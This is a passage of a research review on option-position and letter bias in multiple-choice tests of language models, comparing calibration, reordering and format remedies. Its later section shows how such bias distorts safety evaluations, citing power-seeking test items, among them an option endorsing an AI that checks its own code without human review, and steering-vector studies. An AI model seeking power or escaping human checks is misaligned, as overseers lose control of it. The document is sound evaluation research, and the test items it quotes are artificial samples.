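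Researchers disagree about how well a correction transfers to new material. Zheng and colleagues estimated PriDe's prior on one subject area, and it still reduced bias in others, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were far apart. Bhatt and Ivanova found much less transfer for RBCorr. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 22 percent of transfers between datasets met that standard, and 10 percent of transfers between models of one family or between prompt formats. Using a correction from another model or prompt format increased bias on average. The findings differ partly because Bhatt and Ivanova set a strict standard and partly because they tested a wider range of tasks, including yes/no questions and entailment.

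In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found substantial bias even after calibrating on the same task. Their new method reduced this bias considerably.

Bias on rating scales seems especially hard to correct. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had Qwen3-8B rate texts on numbered scales, then reversed the scales so that, for example, 5 meant "very negative" instead of "very positive". Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and increased the share of ratings whose meaning changed after the reversal by 3.3 points. PriDe raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the share of changed ratings by 0.7 points. The model may associate high numbers with good ratings, and division cannot remove such an association between number and text because it is not a constant preference.

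### Hidden probabilities and written reasoning

Calibration requires the probability of every answer, which many commercial services don't reveal. Some report only the 20 most likely tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, and these may not include the first token of an unlikely label. Zheng and colleagues worked around this for GPT-3.5-turbo by collecting 100 answers to each prompt and counting the letters. This is expensive and gives only rough estimates. If a letter's true probability is 50 percent, the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points. A letter with a true probability of 1 percent will be missing from 37 percent of such sets, and PriDe's formula can't use a count of zero because zero has no logarithm.

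Calibration faces a more basic obstacle when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The first token of the reply may be "Let's" or "First", and the probabilities of the answer letters at that point reveal little about the final answer. A researcher could instead calibrate the letter probabilities at the end, but by then the reasoning has usually settled the answer. For example, if the final probabilities are 0.999 for "A" and 0.001 for "B", and the prior is 0.7 and 0.3, the corrected probability of "A" is still 0.998. If a preference for the first option influenced the reasoning, this correction does not remove its effect.

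A model may reason before giving a one-character reply. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off in ten leading models and asked for a single character, but most still generated hidden tokens, and four produced between 156 and 512 per item. For such models, an evaluator could estimate the lean by asking the content-free question many times and counting the final answers. But a model that reasons may well detect that the question is empty and respond differently because of it, and the counts would then reflect how it handles a broken prompt.

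### Should an unbiased respondent be evenly split?

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased respondent would choose each answer equally often when the question has no content, but people favor some answers even then. Van Heerden and Hoogstraten (1979), in *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions*, gave 197 Dutch psychology students a questionnaire that contained only answer options. The students preferred positive answers such as "yes", "true" and "satisfied" to their opposites. The position of the options made no difference, although it had in a 1954 study.

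Whether such a lean counts as an error depends on what the answers mean. The letters A to D mean nothing by themselves, and an examiner can place the correct answers at random. Each letter is then equally likely to be correct, so a student who hasn't seen the question has no reason to prefer C. PriDe can rely on this even split because it is a property of the test.

An even split is wrong for the answers "healthy" and "ill", because a doctor who knows nothing about a patient should not put the chance of a rare disease at 50 percent. Bhatt and Ivanova state that the average log probabilities of the answers should be equal only if each answer is correct equally often. A researcher who knows the true proportions could use those instead.

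Attitude questions have no correct answers, so there is no correct proportion of "agree" responses. If a model agrees with 80 percent of the statements in a survey, it may be acquiescing, or it may endorse most of the statements. Batch calibration shifts the model's answers towards 50 percent agreement in either case.

The problem is worse for tests of safety, where a default answer may be the behaviour under test. Suppose an evaluator describes a request and asks whether the model would "help" or "decline". For an empty request, the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.8, which may be a sensible response when it doesn't know what someone wants. For an ambiguous request, it gives "decline" 0.65 and "help" 0.35. Contextual calibration divides these by the probabilities for the empty request and rescales them, which raises "help" to 0.68. The evaluator would then overestimate how likely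 the model is to help in actual use, where nobody applies this correction.

A similar problem arises in tests of social bias, where a question often doesn't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is "unknown". Suppose that over many such questions a model gives each person an average probability of 0.1 and "unknown" 0.8. On one question it gives the two people 0.15 and 0.05, and "unknown" 0.80. Batch calibration changes these probabilities to 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. The model's original answer was right, but the calibrated answer is the first person, who may be the one a stereotype suggests.

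*Current Challenges, New Developments, and Future Directions in Scale Construction*, a review of questionnaire design, defines a response style as a tendency that shows in the answers but is independent of the construct, meaning whatever the questionnaire should measure. A preference for the letter B is a response style in almost any test. A tendency to decline isn't one in a test of caution, though it might be in a test of medical knowledge.

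The methods also differ in what they remove. PriDe estimates only the model's preference for each option letter, regardless of which answer the letter labels. If "decline" appears under every letter, a tendency to decline doesn't affect the estimated prior, so the correction doesn't remove it. Methods that calibrate the words "help" and "decline" directly can't separate a habit of using a word from a disposition to do what it describes. For behavioural items, correcting a letter prior is therefore much easier to justify than correcting the answers themselves.

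A researcher can also report a model's lean toward one answer without removing it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always says "yes" scores zero, whatever the mix of questions. This method leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it requires some questions known to have the answer "yes" and others known to have the answer "no".

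### How survey researchers separate style from content

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, and they mostly tried to estimate response style and content together. The simplest example uses reverse-keyed statements, and the same algebra separates position from content when two options swap places. On a scale from −2 to +2, someone who answers +2 to a statement and −1 to its reverse has a style of 0.5 (half the sum) and an attitude of 1.5 (half the difference). This method doesn't assume that attitudes average zero, so its estimates preserve a respondent's strong views.

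When many people respond to many statements, researchers can use factor analysis to find groups of answers that rise and fall together. *Response Style and Content Measures From Personality Inventories* (Messick, 1960) used it to separate the content of personality scales from acquiescence and from a preference for desirable answers. The paper treated content and style as distinct dimensions that might still be correlated. If they are, removing all of the style also removes some of the content. Factor analysis also needs many respondents who differ from one another, whereas an evaluator often has a single model. The evaluator could get that variation by treating several models or prompts as a sample of respondents, but this would work only if their answers share a common structure.

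Jackson and Messick (1960), in *Acquiescence and Desirability as Response Determinants on the MMPI*, used a method closer to batch calibration. They built five new scales from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire with true/false statements. The statements on these scales varied randomly in content but systematically in how desirable they sounded. The effects of content should roughly cancel on such a scale, so a surplus of "true" answers suggests a tendency to answer "true" regardless of content. Batch calibration also averages over real items, but it uses whatever items the test contains. If all of them are dangerous requests, their content favors the same answer and its effects don't cancel.

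The empty question may also greatly overstate a response habit's effect on ordinary questions. According to the survey work *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles*, response habits have more influence the less a respondent is able to answer from the content, and an empty question has no content. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments suggest that this overstatement happens in some models, because Qwen3 14B leaned towards one position far more strongly when the two portfolios were identical than when they differed. Subtracting the larger lean from its ordinary choices would overcorrect them and leave a strong lean towards the other position.

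## Do reordering the options and changing the answer format work better?

An evaluator can show the options in several orders, so that a model's preference helps each option in turn, rather than estimating the preference and dividing it out. Another approach is to change the format so that there are no letters for the model to prefer. Combining even two orders makes a model's choices considerably steadier, which PriDe does not do, and some of the other formats work on models whose probabilities the evaluator can't see. But extra orders require extra prompts, and every change of format introduces new errors.

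### Rules for combining several orders

An evaluator who has asked a question in several orders needs a rule for combining the results. Averaging takes the probability the model gave each option's content in each order and picks the option with the highest mean. A majority vote counts only which option the model chose each time. The reversal product, which comes from *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024), multiplies the probability of each option $o$ in one order by its probability in the reversed order:

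$$\text{score}(o) = p(o \mid \text{order}) \times p(o \mid \text{reversed order})$$

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.5 at A and 0.2 at D after the order is reversed, and gives another option 0.3 at B and 0.4 at C. Both options average 0.35, but the products of their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.12. Choosing the higher product therefore selects the second option, whose probability depends less on its position.

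Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example in which a vote fails. They asked a small Qwen model, with its weights rounded to save memory, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. Its answer was "A" in all four rotations of the options, so every option got one vote. Averaging the probabilities across rotations picked the correct option, flashlights and batteries, with 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

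Such cases were too uncommon to affect accuracy much. Khan and colleagues compared three rules (mean probability, mean log probability and majority vote), which scored within about a point of one another with four option orders. Averaging log probabilities gave the most stable answers. This fits the algebra behind PriDe, since averaging log probabilities over the rotations exactly cancels a fixed letter preference, while averaging probabilities doesn't always remove it.

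Measuring that steadiness takes some care. If an evaluator always combines the same four rotations, the result is the same whichever rotation comes first, so the flip rate is zero by construction. Khan and colleagues therefore compared the combined answer from four rotations with the combined answer from four rotations of the reversed list. Here are their results for two small models with unrounded weights, averaging probabilities:

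| | Qwen3-0.6B, one order | Qwen3-0.6B, four orders | Qwen3-1.7B, one order | Qwen3-1.7B, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 54.8% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Answers that differ between the two sets | 41.6% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 15.3% |

The second order alone brought more than half of the gain in accuracy. Averaging also made the smaller model's confidence more realistic. In a single order, it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 and was right 49 percent of the time. After averaging, the figures were 0.58 and 55 percent. But reordering to cancel a preference does little for a model that doesn't know the answers. When the researchers rounded the weights so coarsely that the model scored 25.4 percent, about the same as guessing, averaging over four orders raised its accuracy only to 26.0 percent.

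Taking a majority vote across different option orders requires only the model's written answers. *PageRecall* used this method to counter its system's tendency to choose "D", asking each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation. If all three answers differed, it kept the answer from the original order. The vote changed four of 50 test answers and raised accuracy from 84 to 92 percent. The final answer was still "D" on 20 questions, down from 22. Three orders can't put each of four options in every position, so some of the preference for "D" may have remained. Part of the gain could also come from asking three times, since voting over identical prompts also removes some random errors.

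### What reversing the list cancels

Reversing a four-option list moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so each option receives the model's preference for its original letter plus the preference for that letter's mirror image. The table shows what this does to four invented letter preferences, in units of log probability:

| Preference | A | B | C | D | Total for options at A or D | Total for options at B or C |
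|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Every other letter | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A alone | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Averaging results over the original and reversed orders cancels a steady drift toward one end of the list, because each option loses in one order what it gains in the other. A preference for the outer letters remains, because reversing the list moves an option from one outer letter to the other. A preference for A alone becomes a preference for the options that started at either end. Similarly, a model that favours only C, as Falcon-40B did, would end up favouring the options that started at B and C.

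Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to models' stored scores on MMLU questions. Adding a drift or an alternating preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, while adding a preference for outer letters widened its placement range. PriDe largely removed preferences of every shape they tried. The part of the models' own preferences that survives reversal had, on average, about half the standard deviation of the whole. A single reversal therefore removes only part of letter bias, and there is reason to combine it with a correction.

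### The measured comparison

Ok and colleagues tested that combination, and each method alone, on the first-token answers of their 41 open models. The table covers tests with at least three options. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from uncorrected answers.

| Method | Placement range, points | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Accuracy | Questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
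|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration (a variant) | 8.2 | 2.6% | 1.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal | 4.6 | 16.9% | 0.9% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product perform about equally well on the placement range, but the reversal product removed about a third of all flips, while PriDe caused nearly as many flips as it prevented. This difference matters for leaderboards. Without correction, the order of the options changed which of two models scored higher in 15.4 percent of pairs. The reversal product lowered that figure to 10.6 percent, and PriDe did not change it.

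The last column shows the drawback of the reversal product. About two in five of the flips it resolved settled on a wrong option, so the share of stable wrong answers rose by more than accuracy did. The proportion was nearly the same for PriDe and batch calibration, but they resolved far fewer flips. The reversal product usually made an existing mistake consistent. In nine out of ten cases where a flip settled on a wrong option, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orders, and it had already answered about two in five of these questions wrong in every rotation. Still, an evaluator who reports only the lower flip rate would give a false impression of how much the model knows.

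How stable the answers appear also depends somewhat on which orders the evaluator tries. In a smaller group of models tested under all 24 orders, answers to 4.6 percent of the questions that were stable after the reversal product changed under another balanced set of four orders. Without any correction, the figure was 14.6 percent.

### Identical labels and full-text answers

If the option letters cause the bias, an evaluator can give every option the same label. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put a dash before each option and told the model to finish by repeating its chosen option in full. A small language model then found the option closest in meaning to that final answer.

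The researchers first tested this on 1,000 questions made of random words, on which no model should score above 25 percent. Each prompt began with five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the test question's correct answer to a particular position, they moved the examples' answers there too. With ordinary letter labels, some models copied the pattern and scored above 95 percent. When dashes replaced the letters and models answered with the full text of an option, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25 percent. Changing how the model answered helped more than changing the labels.

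Nowak and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied on five real benchmarks as the correct answer moved. When dashes replaced the letters, the variance fell on average to a third of what it had been. The ratio ranged from 0.11 on a test of common sense to 0.99, or almost no improvement, on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. The 0.49 for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is probably the most informative figure, because there they didn't change the solved examples. On the other tests, some of the benefit came from stopping models copying the examples, which is a different problem from a bias towards certain options. The new format also still lists the options in an order, so it can't remove a preference for a position.

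Matching replies to options introduces a new source of error. Most models used the required closing phrase in well over 90 percent of their MMLU-Pro replies, but two DeepSeek models used it in only 73 and 84 percent, and the software sometimes had to use the last sentence of the reply instead. Matching by meaning is also risky when options differ by one word, as "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions" did in the Ukrainian legal exam. If a model paraphrases its choice, the reply could be matched to the wrong option.

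### Reading the written answer

Evaluators can keep the letters but read the model's written reply instead of its first-token probabilities. In 2024, *Look at the Text* found that the two methods gave different answers on 10.2 percent of MMLU questions for Mistral-7B and 56.8 percent for Gemma-7B. Gemma's written answers were right 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent for its first-token answers. Its written answers also changed less when the options were reordered, while for Mistral the two methods were about equally steady. In models where the methods disagreed on more than half of the questions, written answers showed less letter bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Much of the apparent bias in those models came from using first-token probabilities, which often did not match the answer a user would see.

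A person or program then has to read each reply to determine which option the model chose. The study trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it was nearly always right on replies similar to those examples. On one less familiar set, the accuracy of the better classifiers fell to about 88 percent. Some replies matched none of the options because the model refused, said it didn't know or objected that no option was correct. The first-token readout never produces such replies, so an evaluator who switches from that method needs a rule for counting them.

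Later work supports the switch for larger models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how real American and German respondents had answered political survey questions. They showed the options lettered or written out, in the original order or reversed, and measured agreement across the four versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with the first-token readout, 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply, and 0.74 when software restricted the model to valid options. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, no method exceeded 0.34.

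Restricting the output avoids the reading problem and takes far less computation than letting the model write freely. But the model can no longer refuse or object, so the data will show an opinion where the model might have declined to give one. Ahnert and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues, who found that forcing a model to take a clear stance changes the option it picks.

### Hiding the options altogether

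The most thorough change is to remove the list of options. The model answers in its own words, and a person or another model decides whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. This removes position bias, letter bias and clues in the options, whereas reordering leaves the clues in place. Chandak and colleagues showed how much a model can infer from the options alone, and they recommend free-form answers over multiple choice.

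Removing the options also changes the task. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell by 35 points when Hanna and Feng hid the options and matched its free answers to the list. Some of that drop came from losing the clues in the options and some from failed matching, but the score alone doesn't show how much came from each. Questions such as "Which of the following is not allowed?" have no single answer without their options, which is partly why Nowak and colleagues kept the list. Grading can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones that are worded unexpectedly. Opinion questions have no reference answer, so the evaluator must sort free replies into categories, which can reintroduce bias.

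### Training a model to ignore order

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the model itself. The simplest way is to shuffle the options in the training questions, so that relying on an option's position doesn't help the model. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO treats each order of a question's options as a separate prompt, while the permutation-aware version pools the replies to all five orders it uses, so a reply has to beat the average across orders.

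The scheme also rewards agreement. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and format, a reply gains one point if it is correct and loses one if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the option chosen most often across the five orders, and loses one otherwise. When the most common option is wrong, a correct reply therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong reply that matches the majority, so the scheme does not favor correct answers over the majority answer on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

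The study tested the trained models in all 24 orders. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of orders that produced the model's most frequent choice was:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of MMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which fits the close link between accuracy and flip rate. The gain did not always extend to changes not used in training. On a test where the model picks the better of two replies, it was consistent on 87.2 percent of pairs when the replies swapped places under fixed labels, as in training. It was consistent on 66.9 percent when each reply moved with its label, and on 62.8 percent when only the labels moved.

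A different solution is to build the model so that order can't matter. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes decision models that process each option using the question and that option's text, but not the other options, and start every option at the same position number. One of them, Von 1.2, had no flips on its order test. The drawback is that the model can't use one option to interpret another while reading it, which would make "all of the above" hard to handle. A letter bias could also remain if the options were labeled with different letters, because each letter would be part of its option's text.

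Training and redesign help a model's developer more than its evaluator, because an evaluator learns little about how an existing model behaves from a retrained copy.

### Which survey remedies transfer

Survey researchers can deal with order effects by giving each respondent the options in a random order. Individual answers may still be biased, but the advantage of a good position is spread over all the options and roughly cancels in the total. This also works well for models, and evaluators can go further by showing the same model every order. A person would remember being asked the same question repeatedly, but a model given a fresh prompt each time doesn't. Scales that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" can only be reversed, for people and models alike, because shuffling them makes no sense.

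Researchers can replace agree/disagree statements with item-specific scales, whose answers name the quality being measured, to counter acquiescence. Instead of asking whether people agree that the city's buses are reliable, the survey asks how reliable the buses are, from "not at all reliable" to "extremely reliable". This leaves no statement to agree with, so it should help with models that favour affirming a proposal, as GPT-5.6-Luna did, or avoid the word "yes", as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It won't help with a preference for the last point on a scale or for the midpoint, both of which Rupprecht and colleagues found in models. The evaluator still has to reverse the scale. A direct test would ask the same models both kinds of question and compare the agreement index with the change in answers after a reversal.

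Offering fewer options makes a question easier for people because they have less to read or remember. This reason applies less well to models, since the whole list stays available to them. Shorter lists are useful in model tests mainly because they take fewer prompts to balance. Putting every option in every position takes two prompts with two options and at least ten with ten. But cutting an exam question from four options to two raises the expected score for guessing from 25 to 50 percent, and cutting options from an opinion question may remove the answer the respondent would have given.

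### Costs and access

The methods differ most in the number of prompts they use and in what they require from the company that runs the model. For 100 four-option questions:

| Method | Prompts | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per question | 100 | Written answers |
| PriDe | 115 | Probability of every letter |
| Reversal product | 200 | Probability of every letter |
| PriDe, then reversal | About 210 | Probability of every letter |
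| Vote over three orders | 300 | Written answers |
| Average over four rotations | 400 | Probability of every letter |
| Dashes and full-text answers | 100 | Written answers and a matching model |
| Free answers without options | 100 | Written answers, references and a grader |
| Permutation-aware training | 100 after training | The model's weights |

Matching adds little computation. In one test with Gemma 3 12B, Nowak and colleagues found that their format took 3 percent longer than letters. Grading free answers with a large model adds more, roughly one extra prompt per question.

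People who run a small model on their own computer can offset the extra data read for additional option orders by storing the model's weights less precisely. Khan and colleagues found that rounding the weights from 16 bits to 6 did not reduce accuracy and cut the data read per prompt to 39 percent of the original amount. Running the rounded Qwen3-0.6B on two option orders therefore read 78 percent as much data as running the original on one, and raised accuracy from 49.4 to 53.6 percent. Rounding to 4 bits removed this advantage, because the smaller model lost 14 points and answered "A" 78 percent of the time.

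PriDe and the reversal product are largely impractical for commercial models that don't expose their probabilities and for models that reason at length. A vote over written answers still works for both, but a reasoning model must generate a full chain of reasoning again for each additional ordering of the options.

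## What do these biases do to behavioural safety evaluations?

A behavioural safety evaluation tests how a model tends to act or what it endorses, rather than what it knows. When the test is multiple-choice, a preference for one letter or position can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Showing the options in both orders stops the result from depending on one arrangement, but it doesn't reveal what the model would prefer on the questions where position decided the answer.

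### Why these tests are exposed

Many items in behavioural safety evaluations have no factual answer. A model can't calculate whether to be candid or kind to a colleague, so the position of the options may decide its answer. Position sometimes decided the answer in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio trade-offs, but never when one portfolio was plainly better. Position bias should therefore affect a test about obviously terrible acts less than a test made of dilemmas.

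The missing answer key also makes these biases harder to notice. A model that always answers "A" on a four-option exam with evenly spread correct answers scores 25 percent, which is low enough to make the problem obvious. On a two-option safety test where "A" is the bad option half the time, the same model picks the bad option in half of its answers, which looks like a real but moderate tendency to misbehave.

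Evaluators also often compare a model's absolute score with a threshold. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios in which either choice was legitimate. The models' ranking remained stable across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, but their absolute scores shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. An evaluator could still tell which of two models is more cautious despite such a shift, but it could change whether a model passes the threshold.

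### How one habit changes the measured rate

Suppose a test has 100 two-option items, each with one bad option. The model always answers "A" on 20 of them. On the other 80, it answers based on the content and chooses the bad option on four (5 percent).

| Where the bad option is | Bad choices on the 80 items | Bad choices on the 20 items | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 4 | 20 | 24% |
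| Always at B | 4 | 0 | 4% |
| At each letter equally often | 4 | 10 | 14% |

If the limit is 10 percent, this model passes only when the bad option is always at B. It fails with counterbalancing, even though it chose the bad option for its content on only four items.

Let $L$ be the share of items that position decides, $r$ the rate of bad choices on the rest, and $q$ the share of the position-determined items that have the bad option in the favoured place. Then

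$$\text{measured rate} = (1-L)\,r + L\,q$$

Counterbalancing sets $q$ to one half, which makes the measured rate independent of the letter the model favours but pulls it towards 50 percent. A safe model therefore looks more dangerous than its content-based choices imply, and a dangerous model looks safer. With $L$ at 20 percent, a model that preferred the bad option on 95 percent of the other items would have a measured rate of 86 percent.

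The pull towards 50 percent can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. If further training removed the habit of answering "A" and the model then chose the bad option on 5 percent of all items, its counterbalanced rate would fall from 14 to 5 percent. A developer could mistake this drop for a change in values, even though the model's choices on the original 80 items had stayed the same.

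### Answer keys in the model-written evaluations

In 2022, Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a large collection of tests that language models had helped to write. A 2024 audit, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, examined the part on advanced AI risks, which has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. One question asks whether the model thinks it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human double-checking. Option A says human input is crucial, and option B says "Of course, let's start doing that today". The model must reply with a single letter, and B counts as power-seeking.

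People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. On the power-seeking questions, Claude 3 Haiku was scored as giving the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written ones and 88 percent of the model-written ones. Option bias is only one possible reason for this gap. The auditors also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted, which turns a rate of 12 percent into 88. All the human-written questions, and none of the model-written ones, ended with "Answer:". A few options contained hints such as "(DON'T PICK THIS)". When the auditors used a newer model to generate questions on the same topics as the human-written ones, the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, averaged over the categories.

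Other items in the collection describe a persona and accept only "Yes" or "No". These need balance in both the letters and the words. Swapping "Yes" and "No" between A and B balances the letters, but each item's bad answer is still the same word. If that word is "Yes" on every item, a model that avoids "Yes" will look safe in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided "yes" in Huang's moral dilemmas. An evaluator can detect such avoidance only by including items whose bad answer is "No".

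Balancing the answer key doesn't guarantee that a result holds equally for every label. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used these items to study steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. They randomised both the letter and the yes/no wording of the answer that showed the behaviour, but the vectors still worked better for some labels than others. Steering was easier towards B on one test of willingness to accept a new goal, and towards A on one test of self-awareness. It was also generally easier towards "Yes" than "No". On several tests, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the items.

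Tan and colleagues note that calibration can't fix this, because it corrects how likely a model is to give an answer, not how much an intervention changes that likelihood. They tested two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, so the particular preferences they found may not apply to current models. An evaluator who reports that an intervention reduced a behaviour by 10 points on average should still check whether the reduction came mainly from items with one label.

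### A bias test close to its threshold

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows how much option order matters to a pass mark. Han trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. KoBBQ's ambiguous questions ask which of two people did something when the passage doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". Han decided in advance that, to pass, the safety-trained version had to choose "unknown" on at least 93 percent of these questions.

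Han measured the effect of position by asking 1,402 ambiguous questions with the three options in each of their three rotations. The model chose "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when it came first, 95.4 percent when it came second and 95.2 percent when it came third. Overall, it chose the first option 31.8 percent of the time, compared with the 33.3 percent expected if position had no effect. On 7.8 percent of the questions, the order of the options determined whether the model chose "unknown" or named a person.

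Han then ran a larger set of 8,139 ambiguous questions under ten arrangements, each giving every question one of the three rotations. The share of "unknown" answers ranged from 92.60 to 93.16 percent. The model failed the criterion under eight arrangements and passed under two.

These results also support the view that option bias has little effect on aggregate scores. Scores under the ten arrangements differed by barely half a point. On the smaller set, position changed the model's behaviour on about one question in thirteen, but most of those changes cancelled out, so the score from a single arrangement was only 0.21 points from the average over all three rotations.

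The position effects cancel out because there are many questions and the positions are mixed. If position changes the behaviour on 7.8 percent of 8,139 questions, it affects about 635 of them. Each of these gives one result in two positions and the other result in the third. If the positions are random and the questions independent, the standard deviation of the overall score is about 0.15 percentage points, close to the 0.17 that Han found across the ten arrangements.

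Adding items to a test reduces the error from position bias only if the order of the options varies. In the earlier example, position decides the answer to 20 percent of the items. With 1,000 items, each shown in one random order, the measured rate will typically be within 0.7 points of 14 percent. With 50 items, the typical error is 3.2 points. In Han's test, always listing "unknown" first would have lowered the score by 1.8 points compared with the balanced average, however many questions the test had.

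A stable average can also be far from the rate that the evaluation is meant to measure. The 14 percent in the example hardly varies on a long test, but it is well above the 5 percent on the items that the model answered based on their content.

The Korean verdict is uncertain because of the choice of questions as well as the order of the options. The ten arrangements averaged 92.81 percent, so "fail" is a reasonable verdict on this exact set of questions. But if the questions are treated as a sample from a wider range of situations, the score has a standard error of about 0.29 points even if every question is independent. The questions aren't independent, because Han's version of the test builds them from only 264 templates. A score of 92.8 percent therefore can't show whether the model would score above or below 93 percent on new questions of the same kind.

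### Why dropping the affected items can mislead

An evaluator could discard the items where the position of the options determines the model's answer, and report the rate of bad choices on the rest. In the example with 100 items, this gives four bad choices out of 80, or 5 percent. But that rate describes the whole test only if the model would make the same share of bad choices on the 20 discarded items, which is doubtful because those are probably the items where its preference between the options is weakest.

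If the model had to choose on content alone, it might pick the bad option on anywhere from none to all of the 20 items. Its rate over the full test could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 24 percent, the two rates the fixed arrangements produced. Under the indifference account, a model that always answers "A" may have no preference on these items. The evaluator then has to decide whether being indifferent between a good and a bad action counts as safe.

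Dropping items also undermines comparisons between models, because each model loses different items. Han's study contains a clear example, although there the missing items were those on which the model answered "unknown". Researchers often report what share of a model's other answers follow the stereotype:

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model named a person | 1,620 | 575 |
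| Stereotyped answers among them | 1,397 | 535 |
| Stereotyped share of those answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |

After safety training, the model gave fewer than half as many stereotyped answers. The training removed 827 of the original stereotyped answers and added only 11 on questions where the model had previously said "unknown". The share in the last row rose because the model also stopped answering many of the questions that had produced other answers, so it looks more prejudiced by that measure. Han concludes that comparing these shares can't show a change in the model's preferences when the training also changes which questions it answers.

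Replies that a program can't read cause a similar problem. The safety-trained model gave 148 of them on the ambiguous questions. Han reread the original text and found that the model had chosen a person in 42 of these replies, and that in 34 of those it chose the person the stereotype suggests. Scoring every unreadable reply as going against the stereotype would have been wrong for those 34.

### When a fixed letter looks like a balanced opinion

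Counterbalancing causes a different problem in tests of how firmly a model holds its values. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 workplace and everyday dilemmas in Korean, such as whether to favour consistency or mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times in each order of the options. For one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because each value was option B in half of the trials, the model chose each value 20 times and looks perfectly balanced in a summary that counts only the chosen values.

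Researchers often summarise such results with an index of how concentrated the choices are. For $n$ dilemmas, with $P_i$ as the share of answers that favour the first value in dilemma $i$, the index is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\lvert P_i - 0.5\rvert$$

The score is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if it always splits evenly. A low score could mean that the model is undecided, or it could mean position lock, the paper's term for giving mostly the same letter in both orders of the options.

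Won and colleagues retested the three models with the lowest index under other conditions. They first used the software through which each model is often deployed, which for the two Claude models was a command-line program for subscribers. In later tests, they sent requests directly to the developer's API, with and without reasoning.

| Model | Original software: index | Direct, no reasoning: index | Direct, with reasoning: index | Locked dilemmas out of 18, in the same order |
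|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 11, 7, 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 9, 5, 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | – | 0.63 | 18, –, 4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned nothing when it had no room to reason, so it has no middle result. Its results changed the most: it looked almost completely undecided at first and fairly decided later. An auditor who saw only the first result could have reported that the model had no particular values.

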